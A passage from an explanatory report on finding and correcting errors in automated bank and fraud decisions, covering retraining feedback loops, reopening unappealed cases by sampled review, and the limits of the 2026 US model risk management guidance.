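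Staff can also misread a real change. Manapat describes retraining a fraud model after a year and finding that the new version performed much worse. This was mainly because the first model had blocked so much fraud that the new training data no longer represented all payments, although an obvious explanation was that fraudsters had adapted. Weighted exceptions solve this problem because they show what payments would look like without any blocking.

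Drift alarms detect changes, so they will not detect a mistake that has been there from the start. For example, if a model has always refused applicants whose income dipped during parental leave, another such refusal will not set off an alarm.

### Reopening cases that nobody appealed

The bank that found parental leave was causing wrongful refusals could search its files for that one cause. A more general method is to run past cases through the corrected rule or model and consider reopening those whose outcome changes. This requires the organisation to have kept the original data and the version of the model that made each decision.

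Some of the changed outcomes will be wrong too, so staff should check a random sample before all the original decisions are reversed. Suppose the corrected model would approve 3,000 people whom the bank refused. Staff review 200 of these cases and agree with 120 of the approvals. The bank can then expect that roughly 1,600 to 2,000 of the 3,000 refusals were wrong, which would justify the 1,000 hours needed to review all 3,000. If staff had agreed with only four of the approvals, the correction would probably be too broad.

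Some errors don't come from a rule that staff can rerun. Tax and colleagues suggest grouping suspected frauds that share a feature, such as an internet address, into one investigation. The same approach could help honest customers. If a bank finds that it wrongly blocked a student because her university's network looked suspicious, it can search for everyone else it blocked on that network.

An audit finds only some of the causes of error. If 3,000 audited cases contain 60 errors, a cause responsible for 10% of errors will appear about six times, but one responsible for 1% may not appear at all. Reopening cases may also come too late for some people. A bank can then offer a loan, but the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

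### What American bank supervisors now expect

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, covers several of the methods above. It says banks should generally validate a model before its first use, compare its predictions with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The people who challenge a model should be independent and have enough influence to get it changed.

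Under the guidance, banks should apply the same principles to vendor models, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. They should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, which could all fail together.

But the guidance is not binding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

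It also leaves out much of the software that makes high-volume decisions. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so Robodebt's income averaging might not count as a model. It also excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, though the Federal Reserve still expects banks to decide on suitable controls for them. The agencies plan to ask for information about both, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

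The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial harm and doesn't ask lenders to find out how refused applicants would have repaid.
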